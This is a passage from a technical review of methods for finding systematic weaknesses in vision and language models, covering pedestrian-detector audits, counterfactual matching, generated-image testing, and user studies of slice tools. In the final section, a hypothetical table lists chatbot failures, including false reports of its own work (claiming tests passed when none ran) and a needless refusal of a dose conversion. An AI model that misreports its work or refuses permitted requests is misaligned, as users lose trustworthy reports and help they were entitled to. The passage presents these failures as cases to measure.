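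Researchers disagree most about skin tone. Li and colleagues found a significant gap in three of the eight detectors, and all three missed more light-skinned than dark-skinned people. Yet an earlier version of the paper was titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) apparently summarises that version, reporting that detectors were more likely to miss dark-skinned pedestrians and that sex had no effect. It also cites another study, in which two general detectors were better at detecting light-skinned people.

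*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) finds no significant bias by sex, ethnicity or skin tone in YOLO11, a widely used general detector, on two sets of photographs. In one set, about a tenth of the people have no skin tone label, and YOLO11 found those with one about three points more often than it found people labelled for sex. If the sex labels cover everyone, it must have found people without a skin tone label roughly 30 points less often than people with one. The comparison by skin tone would then omit many of the hardest cases. Li and colleagues similarly labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion.

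In contrast to the pedestrian studies, *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) added labels for perceived ethnicity and sex to a well-known face dataset and found notably lower face detection performance for Black people. The findings are compatible because an image of a face is mostly skin, while an image of a pedestrian shows mostly clothing and body shape.

None of these studies supports SWD's Cityscapes result, in which "dark skin" applies to 13% of pedestrians and is the main weakness. Li and colleagues found so few dark-skinned people in CityPersons, a pedestrian dataset built from Cityscapes images, that they did not label skin tone there.

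### Attributes and people left out

SWD's list of pedestrian attributes does not include time of day, weather, distance or posture, so SWD could not have found "dark clothing at dusk". Gannamaneni and colleagues mention the many night scenes in BDD100k when they discuss the weak slices, but they did not include night as an attribute, even though the dataset records it.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, show how much such a list can miss. They used 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, whose annotations give the position and visibility of 17 joints. A program derived each person's posture from these, for example by checking whether a knee bends by more than 12 degrees. The researchers then compared the miss rates of eight detectors, counting only detections with a confidence of at least 0.25. These are the average differences:

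| Condition | Compared with | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | legs apart or bent | 6.8 points |
| Elbows straight | an elbow bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side | seen from the front | 3.0 points |
| Seen from the side | seen from behind | 6.3 points |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | the same joint visible | 21.1 points |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | the same joint visible | 12.2 points |

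With so many people, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report effect sizes. The effects are small for posture and viewing angle but moderate for hidden legs. Still, people seen from the side are often crossing the road, and people with their legs together are often waiting to cross. The figures do not isolate the effect of any one joint, since a parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides the knees too.

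Size does not explain these differences. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only people more than 110 pixels tall, every difference kept its direction and most changed by about a point or less. Repeating the analysis this way is a useful alternative to SWD's approach, which removes small pedestrians altogether.

Gannamaneni and colleagues have sensible reasons for removing very small pedestrians. Neither CLIP nor a person can reliably judge the age of a tiny figure, a distant pedestrian is usually less urgent, and the effect of size would otherwise dominate the search. But the filter probably removes children more often than adults, so it may hide part of the best-documented weakness.

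How urgent it is to detect a distant pedestrian also depends on the vehicle's speed. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking (7 m/s²), a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 83 metres from 100 km/h. At the longer distance, a pedestrian covers about a ninth as many pixels. Trains need much more distance to stop, so the filter is hardest to justify for the railway data. A search could instead keep all pedestrians and compare each slice with other pedestrians of similar size in the image.

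### Misses and false alarms

All of these audits count misses and leave out false alarms, because a false alarm, such as a lamp post mistaken for a person, has no age, skin colour or posture. False alarms can also be hard to identify. Li and colleagues labelled only clearly visible people, so a detection that matches no label may still show a real pedestrian.

Raising the confidence threshold removes false alarms but adds misses, and it can widen the gaps between groups. For YOLOv12-X, a large general detector, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found an overall miss rate of 5.5% with no threshold and 51.3% with a threshold of 0.75. The extra miss rate for people with their legs together rose from 4.6 to 15.7 points. Because an error gap depends on the threshold, testers should measure it at the threshold the vehicle will use.

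Searching for weaknesses in false alarms requires attributes of the background instead. Gannamaneni and colleagues leave them out because the list would have to cover almost everything else that can appear in a street. Zhang and colleagues grouped false alarms by hand, and their groups suggest a shorter list to start from. Checkerboards' false alarms on the background were mostly vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. Many of its other false alarms were second boxes around a person it had already detected. A second box may do little harm, but mistaking a traffic light for a pedestrian could make a car brake unnecessarily.

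## Changing one factor at a time

People who share one attribute usually share others, so the attribute that defines a slice may not cause the errors in it. If a pedestrian detector misses 17% of people in dark clothing and 8% of people in light clothing, but most of the dark-clothed people appear in night images, the lighting may explain the difference.

| | Day | Night | Day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
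| Dark clothing | 20 of 400 (5%) | 320 of 1,600 (20%) | 340 of 2,000 (17%) |
| Light clothing | 320 of 6,400 (5%) | 320 of 1,600 (20%) | 640 of 8,000 (8%) |

Within each lighting condition, clothing makes no difference. Lighting confounds the comparison and produces the nine-point gap, because 80% of the dark-clothed people appear at night, compared with 20% of the others. Developers would gain little by collecting daytime images of people in dark coats, and the gap would disappear in a new test set where clothing and lighting were unrelated.

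Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, ran this kind of check on real street images. They labelled pedestrians in BDD100K by skin tone and found that detectors did worse on people with darker skin. Neither time of day nor occlusion explained the difference. Other explanations remain, and the later audit by Li and colleagues did not find that detectors did significantly worse on people with darker skin in images from the same dataset.

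### Matched pedestrians in a simulator

Holding several attributes fixed in a table soon leaves too few pedestrians in each cell. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) instead matches each pedestrian in one group with the most similar pedestrian in another and compares the model's performance on the two.

They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to generate 7,394 images of one virtual town, and trained the segmentation model DeepLabv3+ on them. Their results table has 24,424 pedestrian records. Each lists the pedestrian's distance, visible share, pixel count, and bounding box, and the 3D figure, or asset, that the simulator drew. It also lists the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover together, which is 1 for a perfect outline.

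The aim was to find out whether some assets are hard to segment in themselves. The method rescales five attributes (distance, visibility, pixel count, box area and the box's horizontal position) to run from 0 to 1. It then goes through the smaller group, pairs each pedestrian x with the nearest pedestrian y in the other group, and computes

Δ = average of IoU(x) − IoU(y) over all pairs no more than 0.2 apart.

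Matching only helps if the attributes are related to performance. With random pairs, the IoU differences had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching on a single attribute reduced this by up to 13%, and adding more attributes reduced it further, with diminishing returns.

Gannamaneni and colleagues then compared the two weakest assets, 9 and 23, with the four strongest. The table shows how far each weak asset's IoU fell below each strong asset's.

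| Strong asset | Gap to asset 9 | After matching | Gap to asset 23 | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

The weakness of asset 9 almost disappeared, but that of asset 23 remained. The gaps for asset 23 grew, which suggests that it had appeared in slightly easier conditions than the strong assets.

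The pairs also help narrow down what went wrong with asset 9. Among the pedestrians drawn with asset 4, those that the method paired with asset 9 had an average IoU of 0.41, while the rest had 0.60. The model therefore also does badly on asset 4 when it appears in circumstances typical of asset 9. The study does not identify the cause, but a tester can look for it by comparing the paired and unpaired pedestrians.

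Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that more training images of asset 23 could help, while more of asset 9 probably would not, but they did not retrain the model to test this. The model performed best on asset 26, which had twice as many examples as asset 23. However, it also performed well on asset 8, which had far fewer examples than asset 9, so a shortage of examples does not by itself explain poor performance.

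Matching controls only the attributes in the table. If asset 23 stood mostly in shadow, or wore clothes the colour of the pavement, the gap would remain after matching even though the figure itself did not cause it. The same caution would apply to matching slices from the Systematic Weakness Detector, which Gannamaneni and colleagues built later.

Matching can also hide a real effect. An asset representing a child is hard to segment partly because it is small, and pairing it with equally small adults removes that difference. The records also come from the training images and exclude pedestrians with an IoU of 0, whom the model missed completely. The results therefore show how well the model outlines people it at least partly found in those images, not whether it will find people in new ones.

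### Generating images and captioning the failures

Matching needs suitable pairs in the existing data. A text-to-image model, which draws a picture from a description, can instead supply images of conditions that the data lack. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used this to search for failures without choosing the conditions beforehand:

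1. Imagen, a text-to-image model, draws many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. The method collects the pictures that the classifier gets wrong and groups similar ones.
3. Flamingo, a captioning model, describes each group.
4. Imagen draws new pictures from the caption, and the method compares the classifier's failure rate with the rate for the plain prompt.
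5. The method tests each sentence of the caption separately and drops adjectives, to find a short description that still causes failures.

For a ResNet-50 classifier, the researchers started with three classes and one wrong answer for each. They generated images until the classifier had given that answer 20 times, which took about 15 million images in total.

| Class | Wrong answer | Plain prompt | Added condition | With the condition |
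|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | bee | 0.0014% | on a flower | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | chainlink fence | 0.00047% | in a net | 1.73% |
| Persian cat | snow leopard | 0.00022% | green background | 0.0032% |

The classifier was about 500 times more likely to mistake flies for bees when the flies were on flowers, but it still did so in fewer than 1% of those images. It failed on 0.48% of the plain generated flies, compared with 8% of the fly photographs in ImageNet's test set. Wiles and colleagues suggest this is because the generator produces more typical examples. A tester can therefore compare the rates for two prompts, but neither rate is a reliable estimate for real images.

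Imagen could also have drawn a bee when asked for a fly on a flower, but such errors can explain very little of the effect. According to Wiles and colleagues, Imagen draws the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts, which is more than the 0.72% in question. If those images really showed bees, though, a stronger classifier would also label them as bees, and ViT-B/8 did so for only 0.0027% of images from the same prompt.

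To check whether the failures depended on Imagen, the researchers repeated the test with 30 images per prompt from other image sources. The table shows how many images received the wrong answer before and after the condition was added.

| Source | Flies called bees | Crayfish called fences |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 0 → 9 | 0 → 4 |
| Stable Diffusion | 1 → 2 | 4 → 16 |
| Google Images | 0 → 2 | 0 → 4 |

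Every count rises, though two or four failures among 30 real photographs could be chance. A larger check tested five classifiers on 36 more pairs of classes, with up to 100 Google images per prompt. The failure rate rose for six pairs. For example, the classifiers mistook 1.1% of robins for hummingbirds, but 10.3% of flying robins. For the other 30 pairs, the classifiers never made the specific mistake being tested, with or without the condition.

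Wiles and colleagues presume that there were too few images to reveal these failures. That is plausible for rare mistakes, but the original classifier mistook a white envelope with a red dot, one of the 30 conditions, for a ping-pong ball in 75% of generated images. Either the search results did not show such envelopes, or the generated envelopes had some feature that real ones lack.

The search can also miss conditions that the generator rarely draws unless prompted. When the researchers asked for Persian cats in snow, the classifier misclassified them as snow leopards five times as often as it did Persian cats against the green background that the search had found. The generator also draws some rare conditions too often: 9% of its crayfish were blue, though only about one in 10,000 real crayfish is.

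### PromptAttack: searching combinations of conditions

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues avoid this dependence on what the generator happens to draw. In their method, PromptAttack, the tester lists the conditions in advance, as for an operational design domain. To test how classifiers handle minivans, they chose 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which make 18,720 combinations. Most of these factors include a neutral value.

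PromptAttack tested 1,230 of the possible prompts, chosen so that every combination of values from any three attributes appeared at least once. This is close to the minimum, since colour, background and weather alone have 13 × 15 × 6 = 1,170 combinations. Stable Diffusion drew 16 images for each prompt. The method then ranked the prompts by the median probability that a classifier gave to a wrong class, because a few badly drawn images hardly affect a median.

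The image classifier ViT-B/16 mistook 300 of 1,000 minivans for snowplows when the prompt was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", but recognised minivans consistently when only one of these attributes differed from the baseline. Metzen and colleagues plausibly attribute the errors to snowplows being orange and in snow more often than minivans are, and to the rear view, which would hide a plough. Changing one factor at a time would have missed this weakness, so a tester who suspects an interaction has to change several factors together and then undo the changes one by one.

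The researchers checked that the images showed minivans by running several classifiers on them. VGG16 classified 25% of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B only 1%. They also selected 16 matching photographs from a large web collection, first by CLIP similarity and then by hand. Each classifier mistook six to eight of these for snowplows. These errors support the finding, but ConvNeXt-B got six photographs wrong, or 38%, so its low error rate on generated images did not extend to photographs.

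A second search, on images of people, covered 1,371 of the 12,150 combinations of age, sex, region, hair and background. Two classifiers had to choose between "homo" and "ape" for each image. For some descriptions, including "old male african" with long hair, a classifier chose "ape" for up to 25% of the images. Metzen and colleagues note that the generated people looked rather alike, so the weakness probably applies to a narrower group than the prompt describes.

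PromptAttack's success in a test with planted weaknesses depended heavily on the image generator. The researchers made a CLIP-based classifier fail on one of 100 combinations of car colour, car type and background, and repeated this for 20 combinations. With at least 16 images per prompt, PromptAttack ranked the planted combination close to the top. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better than two newer versions, which often spread the car's colour into the background.

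Even version 1.5 did not always follow the prompt. Many classifiers mistook minivans "in front of sunny people" for pickup trucks, but the misclassified images often contained no people. The classifiers did fail on those images, but the prompt does not describe them correctly. If most images for a prompt do not show the right object, PromptAttack can report a weakness where the classifier is correct. Metzen and colleagues know of no reliable way to detect this without a person or some other source of correct labels.

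### Recent tests with generated and edited images

In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used Imagen 3 to generate 5,453 aerial images with 304 combinations of scene, season and weather. A vision-language model labeled these attributes from each finished image, instead of taking them from the prompt. They tested nine vehicle detectors, one for each combination of three designs and three sets of training data. All nine detectors scored more than a point below their overall average precision on urban scenes, and seven did so on industrial scenes.

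The vehicle labels are less certain. Two AI models proposed 53,885 boxes, and a human reviewer approved 58.5% of them. The reviewer removed false boxes but did not add vehicles that both models had missed. If the models missed more vehicles in crowded cities, detectors that found those vehicles would have been marked wrong more often there. Panev and colleagues also retrained the detectors with real images of the weak scene types, but they measured the reported gains on generated images, so the gains do not confirm that the detectors were weak on real images of those scenes.

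Editing an existing image comes closer to changing one factor, because the rest of the image should stay the same, including details nobody recorded. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives an AI agent tools to edit one aspect of an image and measure how a classifier's score changes. The agent can test the kind of hypotheses that language models propose for weak slices.

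The edit may still fail or change something else. *SafeFix* (2025), which edits images to show rare attributes, reports that in one case an instruction to make someone's hair red turned the background reddish and left the hair unchanged. A vision-language model classified over 90% of the edited images as showing the intended attributes, but this check can miss other changes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that an altered image may reflect the generator's tendencies or artefacts instead of the classifier's decision rule.

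*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) distinguishes an image counterfactual, which is any edit that preserves the subject's identity, from a causal counterfactual, which also includes the change's other effects. If age raises the risk of a disease, a causal counterfactual that makes a patient older may also need to add signs of the disease. Testers should leave the disease unchanged if they want to isolate the effect of age, but not if they want to predict performance on older patients.

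Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) make the best comparison with real data in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. Their generator encodes a medical image, changes the scanner type or the patient's recorded sex, and decodes the image with the other information unchanged. They measured how much classifiers' performance changed on the edited images and on real images from the other scanner or sex. They matched the real groups on pneumonia and age for chest X-rays, and on breast density for mammograms.

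| Change | Correlation with the real change | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | 83% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | 96% |

Simple changes to brightness, contrast or sharpness did much worse, with a correlation of at most 0.30 for the X-ray scanners. However, the edited images' correlation of 0.93 may be high largely because performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, was only 0.49, so the edited images ranked about three in four pairs of results correctly. For mammograms, the edits underestimated the drop in performance, especially on one scanner.

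These results support using edited images to predict whether a classifier will do worse on another scanner. They are weaker evidence that the scanner causes the errors, because Stammel and colleagues assume that scanner type and sex affect the image independently. If one scanner mostly served heavier patients, the generator could learn to make patients look heavier when it changed the scanner. The real images from that scanner would also show heavier patients, so results on real and edited images could agree even if body size caused the errors.

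## Studies with people who read the slices

When a slice discovery method returns images without a description, a person has to work out what the images have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested how well people do this, and whether the model underperforms on the groups people describe. The study used a model's natural mistakes instead of planted ones, so nobody knew the right answers beforehand.

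### Naming slices of everyday photographs

Johnson and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise objects in COCO's everyday photographs. They chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each object, they took four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, which both cluster images by appearance and error, and added four random sets of images in which the model had missed the object as a baseline, making 60 slices in all.

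Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning took part. For each object, a student first looked at 40 random images, then at the top 20 images from each slice, where red borders marked the model's misses. The student wrote a hypothesis naming one group on which the model seemed to underperform, selected the images that matched it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Each student read 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, which gave 180 hypotheses in total, three for each slice.

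To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers had CLIP rank the giraffe images by similarity to the description, then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 points lower on these images than on the 100 images most similar to "a photo of a giraffe". The check goes beyond the 20 images in the slice, but it is not fully independent because the images came from the test set that the algorithms had already searched.

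The researchers found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses, and 70 of these (51%) were correct. The share that was correct was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino, with standard errors of seven or eight percentage points. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was significant (p < 0.001). The test treated every hypothesis as an independent observation, although up to three described the same slice, so the p-value makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

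A serious weakness is overrepresented among a model's errors, which may explain why random errors led to a correct hypothesis a third of the time. Twenty random misses by the pedestrian detector would include about four people in dark clothing at dusk, and an attentive reader might notice them.

The percentages also depend on how the images for the check are chosen. CLIP seems to rank clear, unobstructed views higher. The model recognised 88% of the 100 images most similar to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore tried two other versions of the check. The first compared the same matching images with the whole class. The second also used the whole class for comparison, but its matching images were those that CLIP scored as fitting the full description better than the object's name alone.

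| Correct hypotheses | Main check | Compared with whole class | Different matching images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The order of the methods stays the same, but the rate for Domino ranges from 53% to 89%, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages. Individual verdicts are also uncertain, because an estimate from 15 images has a standard error of about 12 points if the model's true accuracy on the group is 70%.

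### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Students found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice, compared with nine in a random set. Earlier work had often taken this kind of coherence as a sign that a slice was useful.

However, the number of matching images did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Its rank correlation with the measured accuracy gap was 0.08 (p = 0.47). Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms. With fewer than 90 hypotheses and noisy estimates of the gap, the study can't exclude a weak relationship, but it doesn't support using coherence instead of checking each hypothesis.

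Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms' preference for errors is responsible. An algorithm can collect the failures from a group on which the model does well overall. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 pedestrians carry umbrellas and the detector misses 40 of them. That is 5%, slightly better than its overall miss rate of 6%. An algorithm that looks for similar-looking errors returns these 20 images:

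| | Missed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| With umbrella | 17 | 1 |
| Without umbrella | 2 | 0 |

The detector missed 19 of the 20 people in the slice, and 18 of the 20 have an umbrella. "People with umbrellas" is the obvious description of the slice, but the detector does not perform poorly on people with umbrellas in general, since it finds 760 of the 800. A slice with 18 people in dark clothing at dusk would look just as coherent, and the detector does perform poorly on people in those conditions.

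A larger test set doesn't solve this problem, unlike the bias that comes from picking the worst of many noisy groups. With ten times as many pedestrians, the algorithm would have 400 umbrella misses to choose from instead of 40. A sample chosen without regard to the detector's errors does help. In such a sample, the detector should miss about two of 40 people with umbrellas and about 12 of 40 people in dark clothing at dusk. The study did not directly test how often this mechanism caused the wrong hypotheses.

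Students also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one that everyone described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. The instructions may have contributed, because they allowed only one group per slice. In a pilot study without that rule, people often named two groups, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes with a striped animal. Two readers of a mixed slice could therefore each have correctly described a different part of it. A team can test each description as a separate hypothesis, but a single reader would not know there were alternatives.

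### What practitioners would do with a slice

Working engineers may be better than students at interpreting slices, but the main study of engineers did not check their interpretations. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, held one-hour sessions with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft. The participants used Barlow, which splits images with a decision tree based on the features of a second network. For each split, they saw the error rate, example images and pictures of what the feature responds to.

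All 14 participants could describe the feature in at least one of the two trees they examined, and 10 could in both. The other four had trouble with features that combined two concepts, such as sky and wires, or wanted more than five examples. The first tree always came from a set that crowd workers had found easy to describe.

When asked how they would fix the errors, participants most often suggested collecting data. One wanted to check whether most tiger cats in the training data had green backgrounds and, if so, add more varied photographs. Singla and colleagues did not test whether the participants' descriptions matched real weaknesses, so the sessions show only that slices give engineers ideas.

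Barlow partly avoids the umbrella problem because each branch of its tree includes both the model's successes and its failures. In one example, the model misclassified 31% of all purses and 42% of those with a low value for a feature that seemed to respond to buckles. The 42% is a fair error rate for that branch, but the name "purses without buckles" is less certain. It rests partly on a few randomly chosen failures, which do not show how often the model recognises a purse without a buckle.

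### AdaVision: testing a description on more images

Several of Johnson and colleagues' students said they would have liked to see more images while forming their hypotheses. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that lets users do this. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from the five billion in LAION-5B. The user marks the model's output on some of them as right or wrong. The next search combines the description with up to three marked images, preferably failures, so it tends to find similar ones. GPT-3, a language model, also suggests new descriptions.

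Forty people with graduate-level training tested image classifiers, object detectors or captioning models. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes using the full tool and another 15 to 20 minutes using a plain CLIP search. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct weaknesses with it, but only one did with the plain search. One weakness they found was that a commercial detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

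A count of failures is open to the same objection as a coherent slice, because a search that starts from one missed umbrella carrier will find others. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested the descriptions. For each of six object categories, they took five AdaVision descriptions and retrieved 50 matching images per description that users had not already seen. They did the same with descriptions that two automatic captioning methods had written for Domino's clusters.

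| Average failure rate | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's descriptions clearly identified harder images, even for ResNet-50, which its users had not been testing. The comparison with Domino is less fair because Domino's clusters came from ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per class. ViT-H/14 gets about 11% of images wrong, so Domino had around six mistakes per class to form five groups. In addition, 62% of the captions from the first method and 33% from the second were nonsensical or did not mention the object, and the table excludes these. The students in Johnson and colleagues' study did much better with Domino's slices, but their model was weaker and made many more errors, so the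 two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from human readers.

Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 images, 20 for each of the 30 AdaVision descriptions. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 ordinary images of the same objects.

| Accuracy | Before | Ordinary images | AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New LAION images of the weak groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
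| Google images of the weak groups | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Related groups, to check for side effects | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet overall | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

About ten of the 19 points gained on the new LAION images come from ordinary pictures, and the other nine come from choosing images of the weak groups. Gao and colleagues used the related groups to check that the repair had not merely moved the errors. For example, the model had mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, so they checked that it could still recognise consommé. The descriptions were therefore specific enough to act on, at least for one large classifier, six everyday objects and a single round of repair.

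### VLSlice: looking for counterexamples

Johnson and colleagues note that most tools retrieve images similar to those that suggested the hypothesis, and propose showing images that contradict it instead. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, had built something close to this for studying social biases in CLIP. A user enters a plain caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a second one, such as "a photo of a CEO". The tool ranks 3,000 images by how well they fit each caption and computes

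ΔC = percentile for the second caption − percentile for the first.

An image at the 40th percentile for "person" and the 90th for "CEO" has a ΔC of 0.5. The tool clusters images that look alike and have similar values of ΔC. Once the user has started a slice, the tool can show counterfactual clusters, which look similar to the slice but have a ΔC of the opposite sign.

In a study with 22 people trained in AI, half used VLSlice and half used a plain list sorted by ΔC. Both groups searched for biases in the captions "CEO" and "nice house". VLSlice users collected about 85 more images per task. To measure coherence, Slyman and colleagues replaced up to two images in a sample from each slice and asked annotators to find the replacements. For "CEO", the annotators' F1 score was 0.59 with VLSlice and 0.42 with the list. For "nice house", it was 0.46 and 0.20. VLSlice did not significantly reduce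 the number of matching images that users overlooked.

Many participants with the plain list labelled a slice "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits, then moved on. They rated the coherence of their slices at 5.1 out of 7, even though the annotators' results were poor. One VLSlice user made the same mistake at first, but after exploring the counterfactual clusters he renamed the slice "men in suits" and looked for women's formal clothing separately. This is only one case, and the study measured coherence, not whether the users' claims about CLIP were correct. Still, the case shows how a counterexample can correct a name that more images like the first ones would only have reinforced.

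*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* describes the same kind of reasoning in a different setting. Participants in this 2025 study watched clips of a faulty agent and tried to identify what triggered the fault. One participant saw the fault occur when the agent was in a certain position in lane 2. He planned to search for clips with the same position in other lanes, which could show that the lane was irrelevant. He also considered whether lane 2 alone was the trigger, but a search quickly ruled that out.

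Slices require more caution because a tester can easily find counterexamples to a true hypothesis. The pedestrian detector does underperform on people in dark clothing at dusk, yet it finds 280 of the 400. Counterexamples can help a tester revise the description, for instance by showing that the detected people stood under street lamps. The tester then needs to check the revised description on fresh images.

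### Other readers and other images

Johnson and colleagues tested students, using everyday photographs and one small model. Almost anyone can recognise a giraffe or a pizza, but a layperson may not see the relevant feature of an X-ray. Clinicians might name such slices better than students would, but they might also read a familiar diagnosis into a group that the algorithm formed for another reason. The exact success rates therefore probably don't apply to hospitals or vehicles. The warning about coherence is more likely to apply, because any method that favours errors can pick an unrepresentative sample of a group.

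More recent studies have mostly addressed other questions. Chen and colleagues had four practitioners compare HiBug2 with the older HiBug on photographs of bears. The participants said which tool they preferred for coherence, coverage, insight and ease of use, none of which requires a hypothesis to be true. *Divisi* (2025) presents a tool for exploring subgroups and a think-aloud study of how subgroup analysis fits into data scientists' work and what insights they gain from it. Zhang and colleagues have built an interactive version of GH-ESD in which users select promising hypotheses and submit them for statistical testing, the stage at which Johnson and colleagues wanted hypotheses checked.

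None of these studies measured how often clinicians or safety engineers describe a slice correctly. The 15 chest X-ray groups of Bissoto and colleagues would be a good place to start. The researchers described seven of them wholly or partly as "unknown" and suggested that domain experts investigate such groups further. Several radiologists could describe each group independently, and the researchers could then measure the model's sensitivity on new X-rays that fit each description.

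## Language model failures across prompts and conversations

The output of a language model is often harder to grade than that of a pedestrian detector, which either finds a person or misses them. A program can check a sum or run code, but someone has to judge a summary or a piece of advice. When there are thousands of answers, the judge is usually another language model. An answer can also fail in several ways at once, such as by being too long and getting a date wrong.

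There is also more than one sensible way to group the failures. Suppose a chatbot gives these five bad answers:

| | Request | Answer | Topic | Skill | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scale a recipe from four people to seven | Too little flour, with the note "I double-checked this" | cooking | arithmetic | false report of its work |
| B | Suggest a cake without nuts | A cake with ground almonds | cooking | keeping to a condition | ignored instruction |
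| C | Convert a prescribed dose from millilitres to teaspoons | A refusal | medicine | arithmetic | needless refusal |
| D | Summarise a hay fever leaflet in 50 words | 90 words, with the note "exactly 50 words" | medicine | keeping to a condition | false report of its work |
| E | Fix a function without renaming it | A renamed function, with the note "all tests pass", although no tests ran | programming | keeping to a condition | false report of its work |

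Grouping by topic puts A with B and C with D. Grouping by skill puts A with C, and B with D and E. Grouping by behaviour puts A, D and E together, but D and E also ignore an instruction, so they could equally well be grouped with B.

Topic and skill describe the request, so groups based on them include good answers as well as bad ones, and a tester can compute an error rate for "cooking" or "arithmetic". A group based on a behaviour in the answer, such as "ignored instruction", contains only bad answers by definition, so its error rate is always 100%. To learn how serious the behaviour is, a tester has to count the requests in which the chatbot could have ignored an instruction but didn't.

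### Sorting test problems by skill

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups the problems in a benchmark by the skill they require. A language model describes each problem's skill in a short phrase, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles", without mentioning the problem's specific content. The method embeds these phrases and repeatedly splits them into smaller clusters until each problem is in its own cluster, forming a tree. A language model then names the groups from the bottom up by summarising the names of the smaller groups inside each one.

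EvalTree searches for weaknesses from the top of the tree down. At each group, it uses a binomial test to check whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold τ. It reports the group only if accuracy is also significantly below τ on all of its sufficiently large subgroups. Otherwise it moves down to the subgroups, so that it doesn't report "algebra" when the model fails only at abstract algebra.

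This rule can also make a weakness look narrower than it is. Suppose τ is 60% and a model solves 45 of 100 problems in a group, which is significantly below τ (p ≈ 0.002). The model solves 25 of 60 problems in one subgroup (p ≈ 0.003) and 20 of 40 in the other (p ≈ 0.13). Because the smaller subgroup's result isn't significant, EvalTree doesn't report the whole group and may name only the larger subgroup, even though the model solved only half of the problems in the smaller one. The tests also aren't corrected for the number of groups, an adjustment that Zeng and colleagues leave to the choice of τ.

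On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues check such findings on a separate test set. They use a language model to identify the new problems that require the named skill, and accuracy on those problems should be low if the finding holds. Like Johnson and colleagues' test on descriptions of photographs, this one includes cases that the model gets right.

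Zeng and colleagues report that EvalTree identified weaknesses more precisely and completely than two older methods on MATH and on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. One of the older methods even had an advantage, because it chose weaknesses with the same procedure the test used to match problems to skills. The evidence on completeness is more limited, because it comes from test results that the researchers invented, with lower scores for problems that matched certain skills. This setup favours a method that groups problems by skill.

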